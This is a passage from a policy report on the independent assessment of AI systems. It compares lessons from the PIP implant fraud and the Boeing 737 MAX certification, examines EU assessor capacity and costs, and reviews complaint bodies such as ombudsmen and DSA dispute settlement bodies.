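The court sent parts of the cases back because the lower courts had contradicted themselves about when TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the fraud. One had blamed it for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. Another had required unannounced visits only from September 2006, although the 2004 records already showed no gel purchases. These dates affect who can claim. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that two judgments in 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections.

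Because PIP was bankrupt, the certifier was one of the few remaining sources of compensation. The AI Act's requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance is useful for the same reason. Liability worked less well as a deterrent, since the final judgment on a November 2004 audit came more than 18 years later. An auditor deciding whether to challenge a client is unlikely to worry much about a judgment that might take so long.

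### The 2017 repair

The EU replaced the old directive with the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021. Several of its rules for notified bodies respond directly to PIP. As adopted, Annex IX requires them to:

- audit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years, and test a sample of its products
- carry out a surveillance audit at least once a year
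- test essential materials in the highest-risk devices and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made
- generally replace the lead auditor after three years with the same manufacturer

The third rule would have exposed PIP's missing gel in its first full year. Unannounced audits alone are a weaker safeguard, because a fraud that began the day after one audit could continue for almost five years before the next.

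The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. A national authority still designates each one, but a joint assessment team also examines the applicant. The team normally has three experts, one from the Commission and two from other member states. This makes it harder for a country to protect a lenient assessor on its own territory. The EU had already introduced joint assessments as an interim measure in 2013.

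Nobody has shown that these changes made patients safer. The regulation changed the incident-reporting rules and the audits at the same time, so a rise or fall in reports could reflect either. The absence of another fraud like PIP is weak evidence because such frauds are rare. The clearest measured effect so far is a backlog of manufacturers waiting for certificates.

Medical software that uses AI goes through these notified bodies and so gets the stricter audits, but a stand-alone face recognition system does not. The AI Act does not require any of the periodic audits under Annex VII to be unannounced. It also has no equivalent of the gel count, although one would be easy to do for software. The assessor could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model it tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version customers receive.

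### Boeing employees with the government's authority

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies both the design of an aircraft and each finished plane. It has never had enough engineers to do all of this itself, and US law has allowed it to delegate the work to private individuals since the 1950s. Under its current programme, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises companies to have their employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf.

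Boeing received its first authorisations in 2009. By February 2024 its unit had more than 1,000 people, according to the FAA's expert panel report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees at the time of a 2021 review, World of Aviation reported.

These delegates have to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing pays their salaries. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting inspector could, but the arrangement works only if they tell the FAA what they know.

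### How the flight-control software passed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

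In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019 a faulty sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight triggered MCAS four times in about six minutes, and that plane also crashed.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how the software got through certification. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

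| When | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four delegates who knew told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact", and a delegate agreed | The committee found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
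| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed | Hours later the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials responsible did not know about the redesign until after the first crash |
| 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The delegate did not tell the FAA |

A delegate had also asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

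Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. In Boeing's own test, the response took more than twice as long, but the rules did not require the company to share the result. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as critical to safety. That classification would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA, so Boeing in effect decided how closely the FAA would examine the system. The AI Act gives providers a similar opportunity by letting them judge whether their system is high-risk or whether an update is a substantial modification.

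The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process in certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model, and the MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's delegates were not adequately independent.

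In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of the pressure came from inside the FAA, where managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including over lightning protection on the 787.

The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reached a view of Boeing's influence similar to the House report's, which weakens any suspicion that the House report was partisan. The committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

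### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the conditions:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that change the flight path without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.
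- The FAA approves the individual delegates, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.
- The FAA must make rules requiring manufacturers to have a safety management system, meaning set procedures for finding and controlling risks.

Under the first two provisions, Boeing would have had to disclose how the MCAS software could fail, and the FAA would have had to ask whether pilots could respond in four seconds.

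The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The 737 MAX had an exemption, partly because of the cost. When the deadline arrived, two versions were still uncertified, and Congress let them keep the older system on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. The FAA cleared the larger of the two, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026 after extensive reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

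### Whether the reform worked

The Act required an independent review, and the expert panel delivered it in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. Boeing had reorganised its delegates to give managers fewer opportunities to punish them, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that determines who is laid off first. Some engineers reported that they had a new supervisor on paper but still answered to the old one. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures were working, but Boeing provided none.

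The problems inside the FAA also persisted. Staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegates and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group. The agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

A month before the panel reported, a door plug blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. This was a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault like MCAS, and the FAA responded by limiting 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

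Final checks on finished planes gave more encouraging evidence. The FAA had taken these over from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could resume certifying all of these planes (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month.

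Comparing a delegate's findings with the regulator's is a sensible way to decide how much to delegate, and few regulators do it. The comparison with Boeing would have been stronger if the company's inspectors and the regulator's had checked the same planes without seeing each other's results. Boeing's inspectors also had a reason to be unusually careful, because they knew the company's authority depended on the outcome.

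The comparison also doesn't test how Boeing's delegates handle a new design. Final checks establish whether a plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and MCAS was part of the approved design. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft. The reform of design approval has therefore been tested much less than the reform of factory inspection.

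### Different failures, different remedies

More unannounced visits would probably not have caught the problem with MCAS, because the planes matched their documents, which omitted or understated the danger. Likewise, giving TÜV Rheinland's auditors Boeing's level of engineering knowledge would have done little to protect PIP's patients, because exposing the fraud required checking the storeroom or the purchase records.

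An outside assessor of AI therefore needs to examine the product people actually use, at times the developer cannot predict. Insiders need a protected way to tell a public authority what they know, and the product's managers should not decide their pay and promotion. The AI Act's internal control procedure provides neither safeguard, whereas Boeing's delegates at least had a formal duty to the FAA.

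Aviation's safety record is nevertheless a strong argument against abandoning delegation. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded a commercial flight worldwide between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Between 1968 and 1977, the figure was one in 350,000. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while regulators relied heavily on manufacturers' staff.

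These figures show that extensive delegation is compatible with a very low accident rate. They do not show that delegation made flying safer, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and full certification by government engineers might have prevented the two crashes.

Aviation is also unusually good at correcting its mistakes. A crash is impossible to hide, flight recorders record flight data, and independent investigators publish their findings. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the fleet within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. An AI developer's own staff could reasonably do more of the certification work if its systems' failures came to light as reliably, but failures such as biased hiring decisions rarely do.

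## Staff, laboratories and cost

A law can require independent assessment from a fixed date, but finding and training assessors takes years. The EU's medical device rules are a well-measured example because surveys have tracked notified bodies' applications and certificates since 2021.

### Medical devices: the duty came first

The 2017 regulation that followed the PIP scandal required every existing notified body for medical devices to reapply for designation. Only 18 held the new designation in 2020, and 25 in 2021, when the regulation began to apply. By 2025 there were 52, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association. Most are small. Two of the association's 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each under the new rules, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. The median member employed the equivalent of 22 full-time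 assessors.

The EU postponed the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old rules had until May 2024 at the latest to switch. In 2023 legislators extended this deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others, partly because notified bodies could not handle the applications in time.

The table uses figures from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys the notified bodies on behalf of the European Commission. Each period lasts 20 months.

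| Period | New applications per month | New certificates per month | Applications minus certificates at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to October 2022 | 314 | 88 | 6,130 |
| October 2022 to June 2024 | 893 | 346 | 17,087 |
| June 2024 to February 2026 | 346 | 456 | 14,888 |

By February 2026 manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications and received 18,010 certificates. Notified bodies issued certificates five times as fast in the last period as in the first, but the gap between applications and certificates began to shrink only once applications slowed.

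Pending applications account for only part of the gap of 14,888. The applications included 9,724 for changes to existing certificates and 989 that notified bodies had refused. Manufacturers withdrew others, and one application can lead to several certificates. A few notified bodies also changed how they count, which lowered recent totals.

Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, gives a rough estimate of how many cases are actually in progress. In a fairly steady queue, that number equals the completion rate multiplied by the average time per case. Most notified bodies need 13 to 18 months from signing a contract to issuing a certificate for a quality system, and 41% need more than 18 months when they must also certify the product. At 456 certificates a month and 18 months each, about 8,200 cases would be in progress, a little over half the gap.

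More assessors would not have removed all of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that files spent 58% of the time with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. The notified bodies gave incomplete documents as a reason for 131 refusals and their own lack of resources for 30.

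Deadlines also create surges in applications. Manufacturers had to apply by 26 May 2024 to benefit from the 2023 extension. Notified bodies received 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, and 2,050 in the next four months.

### AI assessors have even less time

In March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric systems under the AI Act. BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. Both accreditations came from the Dutch national accreditation body. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* took DEKRA's announcement to mean that it was officially authorised, but DEKRA must also be designated before it can issue certificates under the Act. It is unclear whether any country has designated an AI assessor.

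Team-NB expects that designation procedures for AI in medical devices may not begin until early 2027, because the EU and the member states must first adopt implementing rules. That would leave about 18 months before the high-risk rules apply to these products in August 2028. Certifying a device usually takes 13 to 18 months, so even a body designated as soon as the procedures began would barely finish its first cases in time.

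Letting existing notified bodies temporarily assess AI requirements before their AI designation should help. But as BSI (2026) pointed out in its comments on the draft amendment, the authorities that approved these bodies checked that their staff could assess medical devices, not AI. BSI wants authorities to treat AI designation as an extension of an existing one and examine only the new skills. BSI would benefit from a shorter procedure, but the suggestion is sensible, since checking a body's independence twice adds little. Germany plans to save time by having the authorities that already handle each product sector designate its AI assessors too, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*.

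The shortage of assessors contributed to the 2026 delay of the high-risk rules. In October 2025 Team-NB warned the Commission that limited capacity could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2025). The same month the German device industry asked for at least 24 more months, citing notified bodies among its reasons (BVMed, *Simplification*, 2025), but it got only 12. One of the legislators' reasons for the delay was that national arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

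Postponement can worsen the shortage of assessors. BSI warned that uncertainty about dates discourages notified bodies from investing in AI expertise, since they can't sell assessments that aren't required yet. If legislators postpone the duty again because of the shortage, investing early becomes a mistake. BSI therefore asked for fixed dates, which the final amendment contains.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, has had a similar start. Its rules on notified bodies began to apply on 11 June 2026, but by 8 September no country had designated any, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026).

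A late start to assessments can cause delays for years, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 AI products need certificates by August 2028, and assessors can complete 200 a year but start only in August 2027. At the deadline, 300 products are still waiting. If developers then submit 150 new products a year, the queue shrinks by only 50 a year and takes six years to clear. Raising capacity by a quarter from the deadline, to 250 a year, would cut that to three years. A small increase in staff can therefore shorten delays considerably when assessors can only just keep up with new submissions.

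### What assessment costs

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. For a provider without a quality management system, Renda and colleagues (2021), in a supporting study for the Commission, estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These are all forecasts made before the Act took its final form.

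California estimated that an earlier version of its auditor register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year for the website, staff, complaints and enforcement, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees had to cover the full cost, each auditor would pay an average of $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. A new profession with few members may therefore need public money for its register at first.

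The cost of deep investigations of frontier developers is harder to estimate. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in model credits, plus salaries. Monitoring a company for years, as the higher assurance levels require, would cost far more. Still, $400,000 is only 0.08% of the annual revenue of a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold.

### Who gets squeezed out

A fixed cost is hardest on small firms. This table compares the lowest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €193,000, with annual revenue. The first three rows use the EU's upper revenue limits for micro, small and medium-sized firms.

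| Firm | Annual revenue | Set-up cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | €2 million | 9.7% |
| Small | €10 million | 1.9% |
| Medium-sized | €50 million | 0.4% |
| Large | €1 billion | 0.02% |

About 65% of the medical device manufacturers that Team-NB's members serve are micro or small firms, and 9% are large. An EY study for the Commission, described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, found that more than half of the device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules. Companies usually drop products with low sales first. In AI, those might include hiring software for a language with few speakers or software that reads scans for a rare disease.

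The EU has tried to soften this. Under Article 62 of the AI Act, assessment fees must be lower for smaller firms, in proportion to their size and market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that set the new dates, also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system that was previously open only to microenterprises. But examining a small firm's face recognition software may take as long as examining a large firm's, so somebody has to cover the difference in fees, and if that falls to the assessor, it will prefer large clients.

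The choice of which company to assess also affects small firms. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argues that an outside assessment costs very little compared with the millions or billions that leading developers spend on training a model. Without one, every small company that builds on the model has to find out for itself whether the model is reliable, and has little power to demand evidence from the developer. This is a good argument for assessing the general-purpose model once, at its developer's expense. Small companies would still need to test their own uses of the model, since a reliable model can still rank job applicants badly.

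### Competing for the same people

The people who can assess advanced AI can usually also build it. Team-NB expects notified bodies to struggle to attract and keep AI experts, according to the VPH Institute's *Team-NB published a position paper on European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. An AI company can offer shares and access to unreleased models, which an assessor with 22 staff can't match. The AI Act's strict independence rules further reduce the number of people who can do the work.

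Public bodies have the same problem. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July 2026. Team-NB's members employ the equivalent of about 3,400 full-time staff to assess medical devices. The EU unit has a different job and far fewer companies to oversee, but it could lose much of its expertise in a subject if a few people resigned.

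Existing assessment bodies may not have staff to spare either. In 2025, staff numbers at Team-NB's members fell for the first time in over ten years, by 8% among employees who do assessments and 21% among contractors. The association objected to a proposed 90-day limit for reviewing technical documents because it would tie up experienced staff, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. The same staff would presumably have to train newcomers to assess AI.

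### How much AI tools can do

AI tools can reduce human work, as they did for METR's investigators at OpenAI. They can check whether an application is complete, compare thousands of test records with the criteria, and write new test cases.

How much time AI saves depends on where a case is waiting. In an 18-month device certification, the notified body accounts for 42% of the time, or about 7.6 months. If AI halved that, the whole process would still take about 14 months. Manufacturers could save more time by using the same tools to find missing documents before they apply.

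DAkkS and UKAS, the German and British accreditation bodies, advise that current accreditation rules do not allow an assessor to delegate a final decision on conformity to an AI system. An assessor that introduces AI into its procedures must inform its accreditation body. Human sign-off is a weak safeguard, however, if the person signing reads only the AI's summary.

AI judges can also be too lenient, as they were in the government institutes' joint exercise, and the tool may come from the developer under assessment or one of its competitors. Assessors should therefore have people recheck a random sample of the tool's findings, including passes, and publish how often those people disagreed with the tool. Assessors could also run a second developer's tool on the same records, although two models can miss the same problems.

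### Ways to build capacity

**Public laboratories** don't depend on developers for fees and can take on work too small or too specialised for a private assessor. Soder and Oueslati recommend building up government evaluators in Europe, with those of France and the UK as models. On 10 November 2026, New York announced a state testing centre at Binghamton University. A public laboratory could also keep the secret test questions and reference systems that private assessors need to compare their results. It would still have to compete for staff, usually on public-sector pay.

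Grants can pay to train assessors before there are any customers. Soder and Oueslati suggest combining grants and competitions with an accreditation scheme and a legal duty to have general-purpose models independently assessed. A developer would be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The exemption stops a shortage of assessors from blocking a product, but a developer that prefers not to be assessed has little reason to search hard. An authority should confirm that the search was genuine, and the exemption should expire once an assessor is available.

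**Professional qualifications** would help developers and regulators recognise competent people. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assessment or know the field. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessing AI takes technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of risk management. Few individuals have all three, so most interviewees preferred teams of specialists. For a housing system, for example, a sociologist who knows how discrimination works in that market may design a better fairness test than a data scientist.

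Groves and colleagues recommend separate qualification tracks because assessing a bank's software takes different knowledge from assessing a social media platform. But the interviewees disagreed about who should award the qualifications and what assessors should do. An exam introduced now might mainly test familiarity with methods that nobody has shown to work. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that the UK already has more than 500 companies offering AI assurance products or services, about 80 of them specialists. A shared qualification would make it easier to tell which of them can do the work.

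**Mutual recognition** makes better use of existing assessors. A notified body designated in one member state can certify systems for the whole EU market, so Luxembourg does not need its own expert in every kind of biometric system. Recognition between the EU and other countries would save developers from paying for the same test twice. But mutual recognition also lets a lenient assessor in one country serve clients in all the others, which is why joint checks on designation matter. It does not add new assessors, and it helps least if every country lacks the same specialists.

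Phasing in certification by risk reduces the number of assessors needed at the start. In the invented example, a government could require certificates for the 200 most dangerous products first and add the others in later years as capacity grew. Police face recognition would come well before AI in toys. Regulators would have to choose the order carefully, because the products left until last would stay on the market without an outside check.

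If a backlog still develops, extra time should go only to developers that submitted a complete application by a set date. The EU took a similar approach with medical devices in 2023, when it tied its extension to a May 2024 application deadline. For AI, developers should also have to report serious failures while they wait, and the authority should be able to end the extension if the system causes harm. Assessors could then count on having customers, and developers could not gain time by applying late.

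## Bodies that hear complaints

Some AI systems will harm people even after passing an assessment, and developers will still assess many others themselves. Suppose that in 2028 Marta, an accountant in Dublin, applies for a job and gets a rejection an hour later. The employer has just bought the hiring software from earlier sections, which shortlists 60% of qualified men and 42% of qualified women.

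Four kinds of body might hear a complaint like hers, though none is likely to get her an interview: a regulator, an ombudsman, a private dispute body certified by a regulator, and the assessor that certified the software.

### Choices in designing a complaint body

A legislature first has to decide who may complain. If only affected people can, the body will get fewer speculative complaints but will miss harms that the victims can't see.

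What a complaint can be about also matters, because different complaints require different evidence. Marta might say that the software is biased against women, that it misread her CV, or that the assessor tested it badly. A body needs data on many applicants to judge the bias, and the test records to judge the assessor. It may need little more than Marta's CV, the job description and the software's output to judge her own rejection.

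The employer and the developer hold most of this evidence, so a body that can't demand it depends on their goodwill. The legislature has to decide whether the body can order redress, such as compensation or a new decision, or only recommend it. The body also needs funding, and someone has to hear appeals against its decisions.

### Complaining to a regulator

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so a trade union or a rival software company can also complain. The authority can require the developer to hand over its documentation and to correct or withdraw the software.

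Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, according to the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The article sets no deadline, does not oblige the authority to decide Marta's case or tell her the outcome, and gives her no right to compensation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act. Under Article 77, reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Civil Measures*, the data protection authority must tell complainants how their complaint is progressing, what the outcome is, and that they can go to court. Under Article 78, they can take the authority to court if it doesn't handle their complaint or leaves them without news for three months. They can also challenge a binding decision about them. The law firm Steptoe describes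 the rights in the AI Act as limited in comparison.

The European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the legislators' justification, which is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies and the right to complain adds to them. Marta can use both the AI Act and the GDPR, but her GDPR complaint has to concern her personal data. An employer could handle her CV lawfully while using software less accurate than the AI Act requires.

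A right to an answer also doesn't guarantee a quick one. From 2 April 2027, cross-border GDPR investigations should normally end within 15 months, or 12 for simpler procedures, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. The employer will probably have filled the job long before then. The new rules don't cover purely domestic complaints, as the law firm Matheson points out, so they would not help Marta against an Irish employer that uses her data only in Ireland. *A missed opportunity for enforcement*, by the digital rights group EDRi, welcomes the 12-month deadline for a draft decision in cross-border cases but warns that authorities could settle disputes early without hearing the people affected.

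Before complaining to anyone, Marta can ask the employer for an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the conditions:

- The employer based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

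The employer must then explain clearly what role the software played and the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It also has little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply.

The employer might reply that the software ranked Marta 212th out of 240 applicants and that a recruiter read the top 20 applications. She would then know that she probably didn't get an interview because of the software's ranking. She still wouldn't know whether the software ranks women lower, because the employer has to explain only the decision about her.

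### An ombudsman that can order compensation

An ombudsman decides individual disputes, usually for free and less formally than a court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints from consumers and small businesses about banks, insurers and other financial firms. It decides cases by what is fair and reasonable, so a borrower doesn't have to identify a technical rule that the lender broke. The firm must comply with a final decision if the customer accepts it. The service can order a firm to pay up to £455,000 for acts since April 2019, a limit that took effect in April 2026.

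The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) records 214,872 new cases and 224,261 resolved ones. The outcome changed in the complainant's favour in 30% of cases, down from 34% the year before, according to the service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. At year end, 157,990 cases were still open. Unsettled legal and regulatory questions, mostly about commission on car loans, were holding up 92,956 of them. The remaining 65,000 or so amount to less than four months' work.

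The industry pays for all this through an annual levy, which raised £72.2 million, and case fees, which raised another £137.9 million. Most firms pay £650 for each case after the first three in a year, while eight large groups pay in advance according to how many cases the ombudsman expects. Seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fee.

Industry funding is less of a problem with ombudsmen than with assessors, because a bank that dislikes a decision can't switch to another ombudsman. The fee can still distort a bank's decision about whether to settle. A bank facing a £200 claim as its fourth complaint of the year would save money by paying the customer, even if the complaint were unfounded.

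Bringing a case cost claims companies nothing, so they had a reason to file in bulk. In 2024/25 professional representatives brought half of all cases. Since April 2025 they have paid £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. Their share of cases fell to 18%, and the share of complaints withdrawn or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. An AI complaint body could charge commercial representatives the same way, but it should exempt charities and trade unions, which may be the only ones able to find a pattern.

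This ombudsman hears complaints about financial services, so Marta couldn't use it even if she lived in Britain rather than Ireland. Job applicants rejected by a British bank also have to complain elsewhere. If similar software had refused Marta a loan in London, the ombudsman could have considered whether the lender treated her fairly, regardless of how the software worked.

A bill introduced in May 2026 would narrow the fairness test. If a firm had met its obligations under the financial regulator's rules, in line with the purpose of those rules, the ombudsman would have to find that it had acted fairly. This would make decisions easier for firms to predict. But a similar rule for AI would let a developer defeat a complaint by showing that its system met the standard, even if the standard did not address the harm.

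### Private dispute bodies with a public certificate

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users of online platforms can take disputes over content moderation, such as a deleted post or a suspended account, to a private body certified by a national regulator. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the body must be independent of both platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its members in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the regulator can revoke it.

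The EU had 11 out-of-court bodies for disputes between users and platforms by September 2026, all free to users (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*). The platform pays whether it wins or loses. It must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, because experts and policymakers feared that binding decisions would in effect privatise the courts.

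Marta could use one of these bodies if LinkedIn suspended her account, but not if an employer rejected her, because a rejection is not content moderation. Article 21 probably doesn't cover a dispute with ChatGPT either. The Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules in August 2026 as a search engine, not a platform (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

These bodies are still a useful test of how private complaint handling might work for AI. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down the decisions as follows.

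| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which anyone examined the content. The lower figure is better evidence of platforms' mistakes, but it doesn't show how often platforms are wrong in general, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are mistaken. The 30% uphold rate in British finance isn't comparable, since the cases and tests are so different.

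The default decisions also show how a complaint body is limited when it can't compel anyone to produce evidence. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but the centre received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of them. The centre says platforms sometimes claimed they couldn't find the content. According to The Sun Malaysia, YouTube's reason was that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data.

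Because the ruling is not binding, the platform can withhold the content, lose by default and then ignore the result. If it were binding, ruling against a party that withholds evidence would be a strong incentive to provide it.

Compliance with the bodies' decisions varies widely between platforms. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin where two of them work. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' conclusion in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted from TikTok 69% of the time and from Meta less than 7% of the time. According to RTÉ, an earlier report by Appeals Centre Europe found that Meta had carried out about half of the decisions against it, but that figure counts only the cases in which Meta replied.

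Sullivan and colleagues trace another weakness to the fees. The system grew out of a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which the possibility of an outside appeal made a platform's decisions more accurate. Complainants in the experiment paid a significant fee, which they got back only if they won, and the result was binding on the platform. The final law allows only a small fee for users, and competition has eliminated even that because people choose the free body. Hungary's body charged about €10 until it dropped the fee in March 2026.

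Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They belong to an industry partnership that runs a working group of platforms, and platforms pay the fees. But the incentive they describe is real, and it is the reverse of the one assessors face. Users who choose a dispute body will tend to prefer one that often rules against platforms. The high overturn rates could reflect this bias, poor moderation, or both. Having an authority assign the cases would remove the incentive to favor either side.

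The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, carried out by outside researchers and published on 13 November 2026, found that the mechanism is working and developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies. The Commission is now evaluating the whole Digital Services Act, including these bodies, and opened a call for evidence on 4 December (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

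### Complaining to the assessor

The maker of Marta's hiring software assessed it under internal control, so there may be no outside assessor to complain to. But suppose the software also has a voluntary certificate from a body that follows ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products.

The standard requires the certification body to have a documented complaints process and to confirm whether a complaint concerns certification work it is responsible for. If so, the body must gather and check the necessary information. Someone who took no part in the certification must make or approve the decision on the complaint. Where possible, the body must formally notify the complainant of the outcome.

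If Marta complained that the assessor never compared the results for men and women, the body would have to look into it. It might retest the software and suspend the certificate. Marta would get a letter but could not appeal. The body has no power over the employer and can't order compensation.

She could take her complaint about the assessor to the accreditation body, which would check whether the assessor had followed its procedures. In California, a member of the public will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to a state agency. Someone may also need to hear complaints about the agency that supervises the assessors. In Britain, a commissioner reviews how the financial regulators handle complaints about themselves. In 2025/26 the commissioner closed 650 complaints, investigated 210 allegations and upheld 24 of them, according to Financial Institutions News' *Complaints Commissioner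 publishes Annual Report*. The commissioner also made 34 recommendations, and by the commissioner's count the regulator refused three.

The table compares the options. The two regulators have separate rows because their duties to complainants differ so much.

| Body | What it judges | Can it compel evidence? | What it can order | Who pays | Next step for the complainant |
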